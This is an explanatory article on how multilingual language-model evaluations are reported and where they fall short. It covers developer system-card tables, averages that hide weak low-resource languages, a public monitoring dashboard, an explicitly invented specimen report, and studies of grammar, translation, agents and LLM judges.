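Uppadhyay and colleagues checked the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 models released between 2024 and 2026. Fifteen of the models have open weights, which anyone can download, and eight are closed. Each release got one point for every "yes" to five questions:

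1. Does the developer disclose the mix of languages in the training data?
2. Does it report results on any multilingual dataset?
3. Does it list the languages it tested?
4. Does it name a technique for detecting contamination?
5. Does it report what that technique found?

The average score was 1.87 out of 5. Open-weight models averaged 2.47 and closed models averaged 0.75. Eight releases (35%) reported no multilingual dataset, and 20 (87%) had no contamination analysis.

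| Criterion met | Open-weight releases (of 15) | Closed releases (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Training languages disclosed | 9 | 0 |
| Any multilingual dataset | 11 | 4 |
| Test languages listed | 11 | 1 |
| Contamination technique named | 3 | 1 |
| Contamination results reported | 3 | 0 |

(The team gives separate rates for the first, third and fifth rows. The other two follow from the average scores and the 35%.)

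Half of the closed releases included some multilingual result, but only one listed the languages tested. Comparing releases is also hard because developers rarely use the same tests. The three most common, INCLUDE, FLORES-200 and MGSM, each appeared in only four of the 23 releases. The three contamination checks, for Llama 3, Gemma and GPT-OSS, used techniques designed for English tests and did not look for leaked translations.

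A low score in this audit is evidence of poor documentation, not of a poor model. Two of the five criteria concern contamination, and none requires a score for each language, so a developer that lists 42 languages and publishes one average gets as many points as one that publishes all 42 scores.

### Three kinds of report from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, gives each language's score as a percentage of the model's English score. The scores come from professionally translated versions of MMLU. In July 2026, the page covered 14 languages and three models from 2025.

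| Percentage of the English score | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.1 | 98.2 | 96.4 |
| Hindi | 96.8 | 96.7 | 92.4 |
| Swahili | 89.8 | 91.1 | 78.3 |
| Yoruba | 80.3 | 79.7 | 52.7 |

This format makes weak languages easy to spot. Haiku 4.5 averages 90.0% over the 14 languages, and only the separate rows show how far Yoruba is below that. The rows also contradict Anthropic's claim in the page's introduction of "consistent relative performance across both widely spoken and lower-resource languages".

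The page omits the English scores, so readers can only estimate the gaps in points. The table puts Haiku 4.5's Yoruba score at 52.7% of its English score, so if it scored between 80 and 95 in English, it scored between 42 and 50 in Yoruba, a gap of 38 to 45 points. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%. After correcting for chance, the model's Yoruba performance is only about a third of its English performance.

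The second kind of report is in the February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A system card is the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model, and this was the first in which Anthropic assessed the gap between English and low-resource languages. It gives Global MMLU results for five models, including one from Google and one from OpenAI, with averages for the high- and mid-resource languages and a separate score for each of the 12 low-resource ones. The table shows two of those 12.

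| Global MMLU | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1 | 92.9 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| 15 high-resource languages | 91.1 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| 14 mid-resource languages | 90.0 | 90.2 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 90.9 |
| 12 low-resource languages | 81.3 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| Igbo | 77.9 | 76.7 | 80.8 | 88.1 | 85.3 |
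| Yoruba | 73.2 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 86.2 | 82.4 |
| **All 42 languages** | 87.9 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 91.8 | 90.1 |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro have the same overall average, but Opus 4.6 is slightly better in English and the well-resourced languages, while GPT-5.2 Pro leads by 4.5 points in Igbo. Sonnet 4.6 scored 7.1 points higher than its predecessor in Yoruba and 1.2 points lower in Igbo. The bottom row does not show either of these patterns.

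The same card also has a summary table that gives each model one multilingual score, its average on MMMLU, OpenAI's translation of MMLU into 14 languages. The table lists Sonnet 4.6 at 89.3, Sonnet 4.5 at 89.5 and GPT-5.2 at 89.6. From that table alone, a reader would conclude that the three models are practically equal and that Sonnet 4.6 is no better than Sonnet 4.5 in other languages.

More recent cards contain the third kind of report, averages alone. For Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic published charts of average accuracy on Global MMLU, on MILU (exam questions in English and ten Indian languages) and on INCLUDE, which uses questions from regional exams rather than translated ones. The card states that "output quality varies by language", but the averages can't show by how much. In September, for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave only the 94.0 average for Global MMLU and an average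 of 93.0 for MILU, from five runs. That card has no INCLUDE result, although the June cards for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 each reported one.

The missing scores matter because in February Anthropic identified five African languages (Igbo, Chichewa, Yoruba, Shona and Somali) as the main weakness and reported an active research effort to improve performance in low-resource languages. The published average rose from 88.7 for Sonnet 4.6 to 89.0 for Sonnet 5, but readers can't tell from the average whether performance in those five languages improved.

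### Results for OpenAI's and Google's models

In the February comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest average gap to English, 2.7 points, followed by GPT-5.2 Pro with 3.1. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had 3.9 and Sonnet 4.6 had 4.4. Anthropic ran these tests itself, which is a conflict of interest, but favouritism is unlikely to explain the ranking because both competitors did better than Anthropic's models in low-resource languages.

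The models ran at different levels of reasoning effort. Gemini 3 Pro ran at its default of high, GPT-5.2 Pro at its default of medium, and the two newest Claude models at maximum. On a sample of 100 English questions, Gemini 3 Pro used a median of 1,078 reasoning tokens per question, Sonnet 4.6 used 246 and GPT-5.2 Pro used 127. Longer reasoning may explain part of Gemini's lead, but GPT-5.2 Pro beat Sonnet 4.6 in most low-resource languages despite using about half as many tokens on the English sample.

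On MILU, where many questions require knowledge of India, the gaps were smaller and the ranking was different. The average score was below the English score by 2.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 2.3 for Sonnet 4.6 and 2.7 for GPT-5.2 Pro. All five models scored higher in Hindi than in English.

OpenAI also contributed the test set, MMMLU, which includes Swahili and Yoruba. Anthropic used the same translations for its percentage table. But Uppadhyay and colleagues list "GPT" among the releases with sparse multilingual evidence, alongside Grok, Mistral 3 and Kimi K2.5. They don't specify which version of GPT they mean, so one can't tell from their list how well OpenAI documented any particular 2026 model.

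### A public dashboard

Readers who can't find a language in a developer's documents can try the AI Language Proficiency Monitor, a public website built by Pomerenke and colleagues at Germany's development ministry, its development agency and a national AI research centre. It tests new models automatically every day. Users can rank models for one language, sort languages by number of speakers or view scores on a world map.

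The monitor combines several kinds of task:

- translation from and into each language, using FLORES sentences
- topic classification, using SIB-200
- exam questions from MMLU and school science questions from ARC
- TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods
- school maths problems from GSM8K

The team gave models solved examples and almost no instructions, because it had no human translations of the instructions and feared that errors in machine translations would distort the results.

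When a test has several versions in a language, the team prefers a human translation. For the 100 most widely spoken languages, it fills the remaining gaps with Google Translate, which had done better than any general-purpose language model in the team's own translation tests. Google Translate supplied MMLU questions in 61 languages, maths problems in 73 and ARC questions in 94. Rajaee and colleagues found that machine-translated tests can give a reliable average score across languages but a very inaccurate score for a single language.

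To combine the tasks, the monitor rescales each one so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

rescaled score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The language's proficiency score is the plain average of the rescaled task scores. The paper doesn't specify where the minimum and maximum come from. If they are the lowest and highest scores observed so far, a model's result can change without the model being retested. For example, if scores on a task range from 20 to 90, a model that scores 55 gets 0.50. If another model then scores 10, the first model's result rises to 0.56.

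Coverage also varies by task, from about 100 languages to 200. A language tested only on translation and topic classification may get a different average score from one tested on all the tasks, even if models handle both languages equally well.

The largest problem with the version of the monitor described in 2025 was its small sample. Each task had ten questions, so even pooling the five tasks that measure accuracy gave only 50 questions per language. At that size, a score of 60 has a margin of error of about 14 points. Averages over many languages vary less by chance, so the monitor is better for showing broad patterns than for choosing between two similar models for Hausa.

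### Six questions for a published claim

Readers can ask six questions about a multilingual result, starting with the ones that could make the rest irrelevant. The questions below use Claude Sonnet 4.6's average of 88.7 on Global MMLU as an example.

1. Which languages does it cover? The card names all 42, including English, and sorts them into three resource levels without naming the scheme. Readers can regroup the low-resource ones because their scores are printed. The nine African languages average 82.4, and the other three (Kyrgyz, Sinhala and Nepali) average 88.0. For a language outside the 42, the result is no evidence at all.

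2. Who translated the questions? The card doesn't specify. Singh and colleagues left 16 of the 42 versions as unedited machine translations, so some of the gap in those languages may come from the translation.

3. In which setting did the model answer? It reasoned at maximum effort and replied in a fixed data format. With reasoning switched off, it scored about 7 points lower, so users who turn reasoning off shouldn't expect 88.7. Anthropic also left out replies that its program couldn't read, instead of counting them as wrong. It calls them a small fraction but gives no figure by language. If 3% of the Igbo replies were unreadable, counting them as errors would lower the score there from 76.7 to 74.4.

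4. How many questions and runs are behind each score? The multilingual section gives neither number. A note elsewhere in the card mentions ten runs "unless otherwise noted", which may apply here. Global MMLU has a small version with 400 questions per language, where a score of 80 has a margin of 3.9 points, so Sonnet's 1.2-point loss in Igbo could be chance. The full version is many times larger, and on that the loss would be harder to dismiss.

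5. What are the weights? Each of the 42 languages counts equally, and the group averages in the card do reproduce the overall 88.7. They don't quite reproduce the published average gap of 4.4 points, since the same figures give 4.3. That slip is harmless, but readers could only find it because the card has a table.

6. What is the lowest score? It is 76.7, in Igbo. The model gets 7.1% of the questions wrong in English and 23.3% in Igbo, more than three times as many. The card doesn't list the high- and mid-resource languages one by one, but it gives the largest gap in any language as 16.2 points, which is the gap in Igbo, so none of them can be worse.

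The results support a narrower claim than "88.7% across 42 languages". With full reasoning, Sonnet 4.6's average scores on translated exam questions in 29 better-resourced languages are 2 to 3 points below its English score. Under the same conditions, it makes 2.5 to 3.3 times as many errors in the five weakest African languages as in English.

The September card for Fable 5.1 gives the number of languages, the reasoning setting and the number of runs. It names only some of the languages in Global MMLU and omits the lowest score, so readers can't take the same exercise nearly as far.

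### The case for short summaries

A developer that has calculated an average over 42 languages already has all 42 scores, so the cost of testing doesn't justify withholding them. Testing many languages is expensive, since one run of the full MMLU-ProX in its 29 languages requires 341,011 replies, and reasoning models may write hundreds of tokens for each. That cost is a reason to use fewer questions or test fewer languages.

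Readability is a better argument for averages. A table with 42 languages and five models has 210 scores, and few people would read it in a launch announcement. The February card is a sensible compromise, giving averages for the groups where most scores are probably close together and individual scores where they differ most. A single average is also enough for some purposes, such as checking whether a new version of a model is much worse overall.

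Noise is the most serious objection to long tables of scores by language. With 400 questions per language, the margin of error is 3.9 points for one language but could be as little as 0.6 for the average of 42. Readers will notice every small drop in a long table, and many will be chance results of sampling. Publishing margins of error deals with this better than withholding the scores. A developer that considers a score too noisy to publish should be equally reluctant to claim support for that language based on that score.

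It is best for developers to put a short summary in the announcement and a full table in an appendix or data file, if possible with the individual replies, which Deußer and colleagues provided.

### A specimen report

The figures below are invented. The first table contains the test conditions and the summary, and the second has a row for each language variant. A real report would have more rows but could use the same columns.

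| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | Reading comprehension, four options, chance level 25%, same questions in every variant |
| Questions and runs | 900 questions per variant, one run |
| Setting | Zero-shot, instructions in English, reasoning on, no reply cut off by the token limit |
| Invalid replies | Counted as wrong |
| Contamination check | 200 new private questions: 95.0 in English, 64.5 in Yoruba |
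| Average, equal weight per variant | 79.0 with English, 76.2 without |
| Median | 84.0 |
| Lowest score | 41.0, Nigerian Fulfulde |
| Variants at 50, 70 and 90 or above | 6, 5 and 3 of 7 |

The column for native readers shows the scores of people who answered 50 of the questions in their own language. In this example, native readers score 80 in Nigerian Fulfulde and 98 in English, so problems with the test could explain up to 18 points of the model's 55-point gap. The invalid replies suggest a second cause that has little to do with reading ability.

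| Language variant | Translation | Score and margin | Gap to English | Invalid replies | Native readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (eng_Latn) | Original | 96.0 ± 1.3 | – | 0.0% | 98 |
| Spanish (spa_Latn) | Human | 94.0 ± 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.1% | 98 |
| Hindi (hin_Deva) | Human | 90.0 ± 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.2% | 96 |
| Swahili (swh_Latn) | Human | 84.0 ± 2.4 | 12.0 | 0.6% | 96 |
| Hindi, Latin letters (hin_Latn) | Human | 82.0 ± 2.5 | 14.0 | 1.1% | 92 |
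| Yoruba (yor_Latn) | Human | 66.0 ± 3.1 | 30.0 | 3.2% | 92 |
| Nigerian Fulfulde (fuv_Latn) | Machine, corrected by people | 41.0 ± 3.2 | 55.0 | 11.0% | 80 |

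## What multiple-choice accuracy leaves out

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between four options. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 10,000 user requests in each of six languages, and writing tasks made up 30 to 45% of them. But of the 2,024 papers on multilingual tests they reviewed, two thirds covered only tasks such as classification and multiple choice, and under a quarter covered only tasks in which a model writes text.

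A model can score 90 on Belebele in Yoruba without writing a word of Yoruba. The score is good evidence that the model can read the language. But people who say a model "works in Yoruba" usually also mean that it writes correctly, doesn't switch to another language, and can complete tasks.

### Spotting grammatical errors

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models on grammar in 30 languages. Linguists wrote 100 sentences per language, half with an error, mostly to test grammatical features that English lacks. The models had to classify each sentence as correct or incorrect. One incorrect Fijian sentence, about eating fish, uses the verb *kana*, which can't take an object, instead of *kania*, which can.

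The team scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. The coefficient is close to chance-corrected accuracy when half the sentences are faulty. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got about 68% right and scored 0.36. Of the 53 models, 29 scored 0 or lower. On average, the models caught 44% of the errors.

These figures make the models look worse at grammar than they are. Linguists could submit a sentence only if at least two of five test models got it wrong, and the team then kept the hardest ones. On a sample of sentences not picked for difficulty, the same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. So strong models catch most ordinary errors but miss many of the subtle ones. That matters much more to a company that wants a model to proofread than to one that wants it to answer questions.

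The test sentences differ between languages, so the scores can't be used to measure a gap with English. A model may also have learned more grammar than its yes-or-no answers indicate. On MultiBLiMP, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, Gemma 4 was almost perfect in the best-resourced languages.

The grammar task is also multiple-choice, with two options, but it requires a model to notice errors, which Belebele never does because its passages are supposed to be correct.

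### Translating there and back

M-GATE's other main task does allow comparisons between languages. Each model translates the same English sentences into another language and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three language models compare the result with the original and score how much of the meaning it keeps. The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 1 and come from the 50 hardest sentences.

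Averaged over all models, German scored 0.88 and French 0.87, while Guarani scored 0.31, Quechua 0.30 and Fijian 0.29. The scores correlated closely with each language's share of the Common Crawl web archive (0.86 on a logarithmic scale). Maltese has very little text there but scored about 0.74, perhaps because it is an official EU language and many EU documents exist in translation.

Low-resource languages are catching up with high-resource ones. Across the study's models, released from May 2024 to June 2026, the average score in low-resource languages rose from 0.33 for the oldest models to 0.51 for the newest, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. The average in high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because it had less room to rise. Few of the models date from before 2025, so the 0.33 figure is uncertain.

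Round-trip translation can't show where meaning was lost, because the same model translates in both directions. Errors in the two directions can also cancel out. Still, the task requires a model to produce text in the language being tested, which a multiple-choice test does not.

Models' grammar scores were only a weak guide to their translation scores, with a correlation of 0.56. OpenAI's GPT-5 family was among the best at translation but weak on grammar, while Mistral's models were among the weakest at translation but in the upper half on grammar.

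### Answering in the wrong language

In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) put 50 questions to eight models in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. The models had to write their answers, in some conditions by way of an English translation, and produced 2,000 responses in all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the responses for accuracy, fluency and completeness against reference answers.

With direct questions, the average total score was 13.8 points lower in Kazakh than in English and 16.7 points lower in Mongolian. Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for multilingual use, caused more than half of each gap. It often answered Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz, a related language, and produced garbled Mongolian. An answer in the wrong language got no points for fluency.

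| Total score, % | English | Kazakh | Mongolian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 90.7 | 76.9 | 74.0 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 | 4.7 |
| Average of the other seven | 91.9 | 85.6 | 83.9 |

Without Aya Expanse, the gaps shrink to 6.3 and 8.0 points. This is the usual problem with averages, here over models instead of languages.

The published averages imply that the other seven models scored about 95% or more for fluency in Kazakh and about 98% or more in Mongolian, so they lost nearly all their points for wrong or incomplete answers. A reader who judges an answer by how natural it sounds would not notice these errors. However, the study is small and relies on one automatic judge, which may score Mongolian style too highly.

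A multiple-choice test would probably have missed Aya Expanse's main problem in Kazakh, because answering with a letter doesn't require writing the language. A model that can process a closely related language might pick the right answer to a Kazakh question and still be unable to write a Kazakh sentence.

### Agents and safety

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a product search or a booking system. In *BABELARENA*, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) translated 699 agent tasks into 22 languages, for a total of 16,077 test instances including the English originals. They ran five models three times on each instance. They also checked whether everything the agent wrote for the user was in the user's language.

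| | Success, high-resource | Success, low-resource | Right language, high-resource | Right language, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3% | 44.8% | 90.4% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 45.3% | 36.8% | 98.8% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 36.4% | 98.6% | 83.8% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 45.8% | 40.1% | 89.0% | 84.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 51.2% | 44.7% | 94.5% | 81.7% |

Success rates were 6 to 10 points lower in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. Agents were also unreliable across runs. In low-resource languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 44.8% of single runs but solved only 29.6% of the tasks in all three runs.

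When agents stopped using the user's language, they nearly always switched to English. Many of these lapses were short remarks the agent made before using a tool, such as "Let me check the weather now". They would annoy a user who reads no English but do little other harm.

The team had a model classify 1,600 failed agent runs on one group of tasks in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. Wrong results were the most common failure in all four languages. In Thai and Tamil, a larger share of failures came from misusing tools or losing control of the process, for example by repeating the same steps without progress. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often such errors occur overall, and two languages are weak evidence for a general rule.

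The difference in cost is clearer. On the same group of tasks, agents processed 1.7 to 2.1 times as many input tokens in low-resource languages as in English, although the conversations had about the same number of turns. Providers usually charge by the token, so users of these languages pay more for an agent that fails more often. Shopping tasks in these languages also took 1.3 to 1.8 times as many tool calls, possibly because agents had to repeat searches that found nothing.

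Some of the drop in success may come from the test. The translations scored 3.91 out of 5 in low-resource languages and 4.28 in high-resource ones, but people rated only the high-resource languages and a model rated the rest. Another model played the user in every conversation and may have been less clear in Lao than in French.

Most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

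### Who marks the open answers

The main advantage of multiple choice is that marking it takes no knowledge of the language. A program compares the model's chosen letter with the answer key, at almost no cost and in the same way for every language. Free-text answers have to be marked by a judge that understands the language. Native speakers are expensive to hire and, for many languages, hard to recruit, so researchers increasingly use a language model instead. But that model is likely to be weak in the same languages as the models it is judging.

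*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested whether LLM judges give the same verdict on the same content in different languages. The most consistent judge, GPT-4o, reached a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) of at most 0.54 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.32 for grades. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages.

Model judges can be too generous. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash and a human annotator both marked 1,238 answers from 0 to 2 on four criteria. On one criterion their averages were close, at 1.58 for the judge and 1.49 for the human. On another, the human gave almost every answer a zero, for an average of 0.05, while the judge averaged 0.57. The two gave the same mark 60% of the time on that criterion, but their agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.11.

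Model judges can also be too strict. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compares GPT-5.2's scores with those of native speakers of ten African languages on 100 samples of language-teaching material, and the speakers gave higher scores on most criteria. Because judges can be too strict or too lenient, evaluators can't correct their scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

Automatic judges are more reliable when the judgement is simple. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), they only had to decide whether a model had complied with a request or refused it, and they matched human annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, but less often in Igbo. A language's resource level doesn't fully predict how well automatic judges agree with humans. In government-led safety tests in ten languages, described by the Frontier Model Forum, automatic judges differed most from human experts in Telugu and Japanese.

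Many researchers don't check their LLM judges in the languages where a check is needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or with known answers in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English. Eight of the papers report no check of the judge.

M-GATE's round trip avoids much of the problem because its judges only compare English with English. On 300 examples, the judges' average score correlated at 0.78 with the average score of three human annotators, and the correlation was the same for low-resource languages alone. But nobody reads the text in the other language, so the score can't show whether a Tamil reader would find it natural.

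### How well multiple choice predicts other abilities

If multiple-choice scores predicted everything else, their narrowness wouldn't matter. The best evidence that they do is from Song, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *MuG-Eval*, who tested writing without using a judge. Two copies of the same model have to solve a problem together by communicating in the test language:

- One copy knows a hidden word and the other has to guess it with up to 20 questions.
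- One copy sees a Belebele passage and the other sees the question about it, and asks for the information it needs.
- One copy describes a short computer program and the other rebuilds it from the description.

A program checks whether the solution is correct and whether the text is in the right language. Across eight models and 30 languages, success at each task correlated at above 0.75 with scores on both Belebele and Global MMLU.

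That relationship is strong, but part of it comes from how the comparison was designed. One of the three tasks reuses Belebele's questions. The comparison also runs from small models to large ones and from English to Igbo, and GPT-4o in English will beat an 8-billion-parameter model in Igbo on almost any language test. A copy of a model may also understand clumsy text that a native speaker wouldn't.

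With a correlation of 0.75, predictions for a single language can also be far off. If scores on an open-ended task have a standard deviation of 20 points, predictions from the multiple-choice score would typically be off by 20 × √(1 − 0.75²), or about 13 points.

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*. They compared test scores with ratings from LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, in seven well-resourced languages. Scores on INCLUDE, the test of regional exam questions, correlated at −0.26 with these ratings but at 0.83 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test in English. Scores on their own round-trip translation test correlated at 0.94 with the ratings. They argue that tests like INCLUDE measure what a model knows more than how well it handles a language.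 When they examined one model's mistakes on INCLUDE, most were factual errors, not misread questions.

The explanation is plausible, but the correlations are based on only six data points, from three models tested with and without extended reasoning. With so few points, a correlation of −0.26 is indistinguishable from zero. It is weak evidence that the test fails to predict users' ratings and no evidence that better scores go with worse ratings.

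Wu and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with 30 models in Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian, using ratings from the same website, then called Chatbot Arena.

| Test | What the model does | Correlation with user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | Chooses answers to school science questions | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| HellaSwag | Chooses the likeliest continuation of a text | 0.68 to 0.81 (no result for Chinese) |
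| Global MMLU | Chooses answers to exam questions | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| XNLI | Decides whether one sentence follows from another | 0.23 to 0.59 |
| MGSM | Works out maths problems | 0.71 to 0.86 |
| XQuAD | Gives an answer found in a passage | 0.11 to 0.30 |

A test's format doesn't seem to determine how well it predicts ratings. ARC and HellaSwag are multiple-choice and predict them well. XQuAD, where the model produces the answer itself, predicts them worst.

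The results for mathematics help explain why the studies disagree. MGSM predicted ratings well across 30 models of very different quality. Skorobogat and colleagues found a correlation of about zero for a harder maths test, but they had deliberately chosen models of similar strength. A test that separates strong models from weak ones can still be useless for ranking the strong ones.

Neither comparison with user ratings includes a low-resource language. For Yoruba and Igbo, the evidence that multiple-choice scores predict how well a model writes comes mainly from Song and colleagues, whose study has the weaknesses described above.

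For now, multiple-choice tests are best for ruling out languages that a model can't use well. A model that can't answer questions about a Zulu passage is unlikely to write useful Zulu. A score of 90 justifies the expense of testing the model's writing but shouldn't replace that test.

### Inexpensive additions

Some of the failures above are easy to detect. Evaluators can ask for a few dozen written answers in each language and run a language-identification program on them, as Song and colleagues did. That should catch most drift into English and much of the confusion between related languages, though a native speaker should confirm cases involving languages as similar as Kazakh and Kyrgyz. It is also easy to record the number of tokens per task, which shows which users will pay more.

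For languages that matter to a product, native speakers should mark about 50 written answers separately for correctness and style, since fluent answers can be wrong. If an automatic judge marks the same 50, the evaluator can check whether it is reliable enough to mark a thousand more. The comparison should include the average marks and a chance-corrected measure of agreement, because the percentage of identical marks looked acceptable in Igbo even where the judge's marks were far too high.
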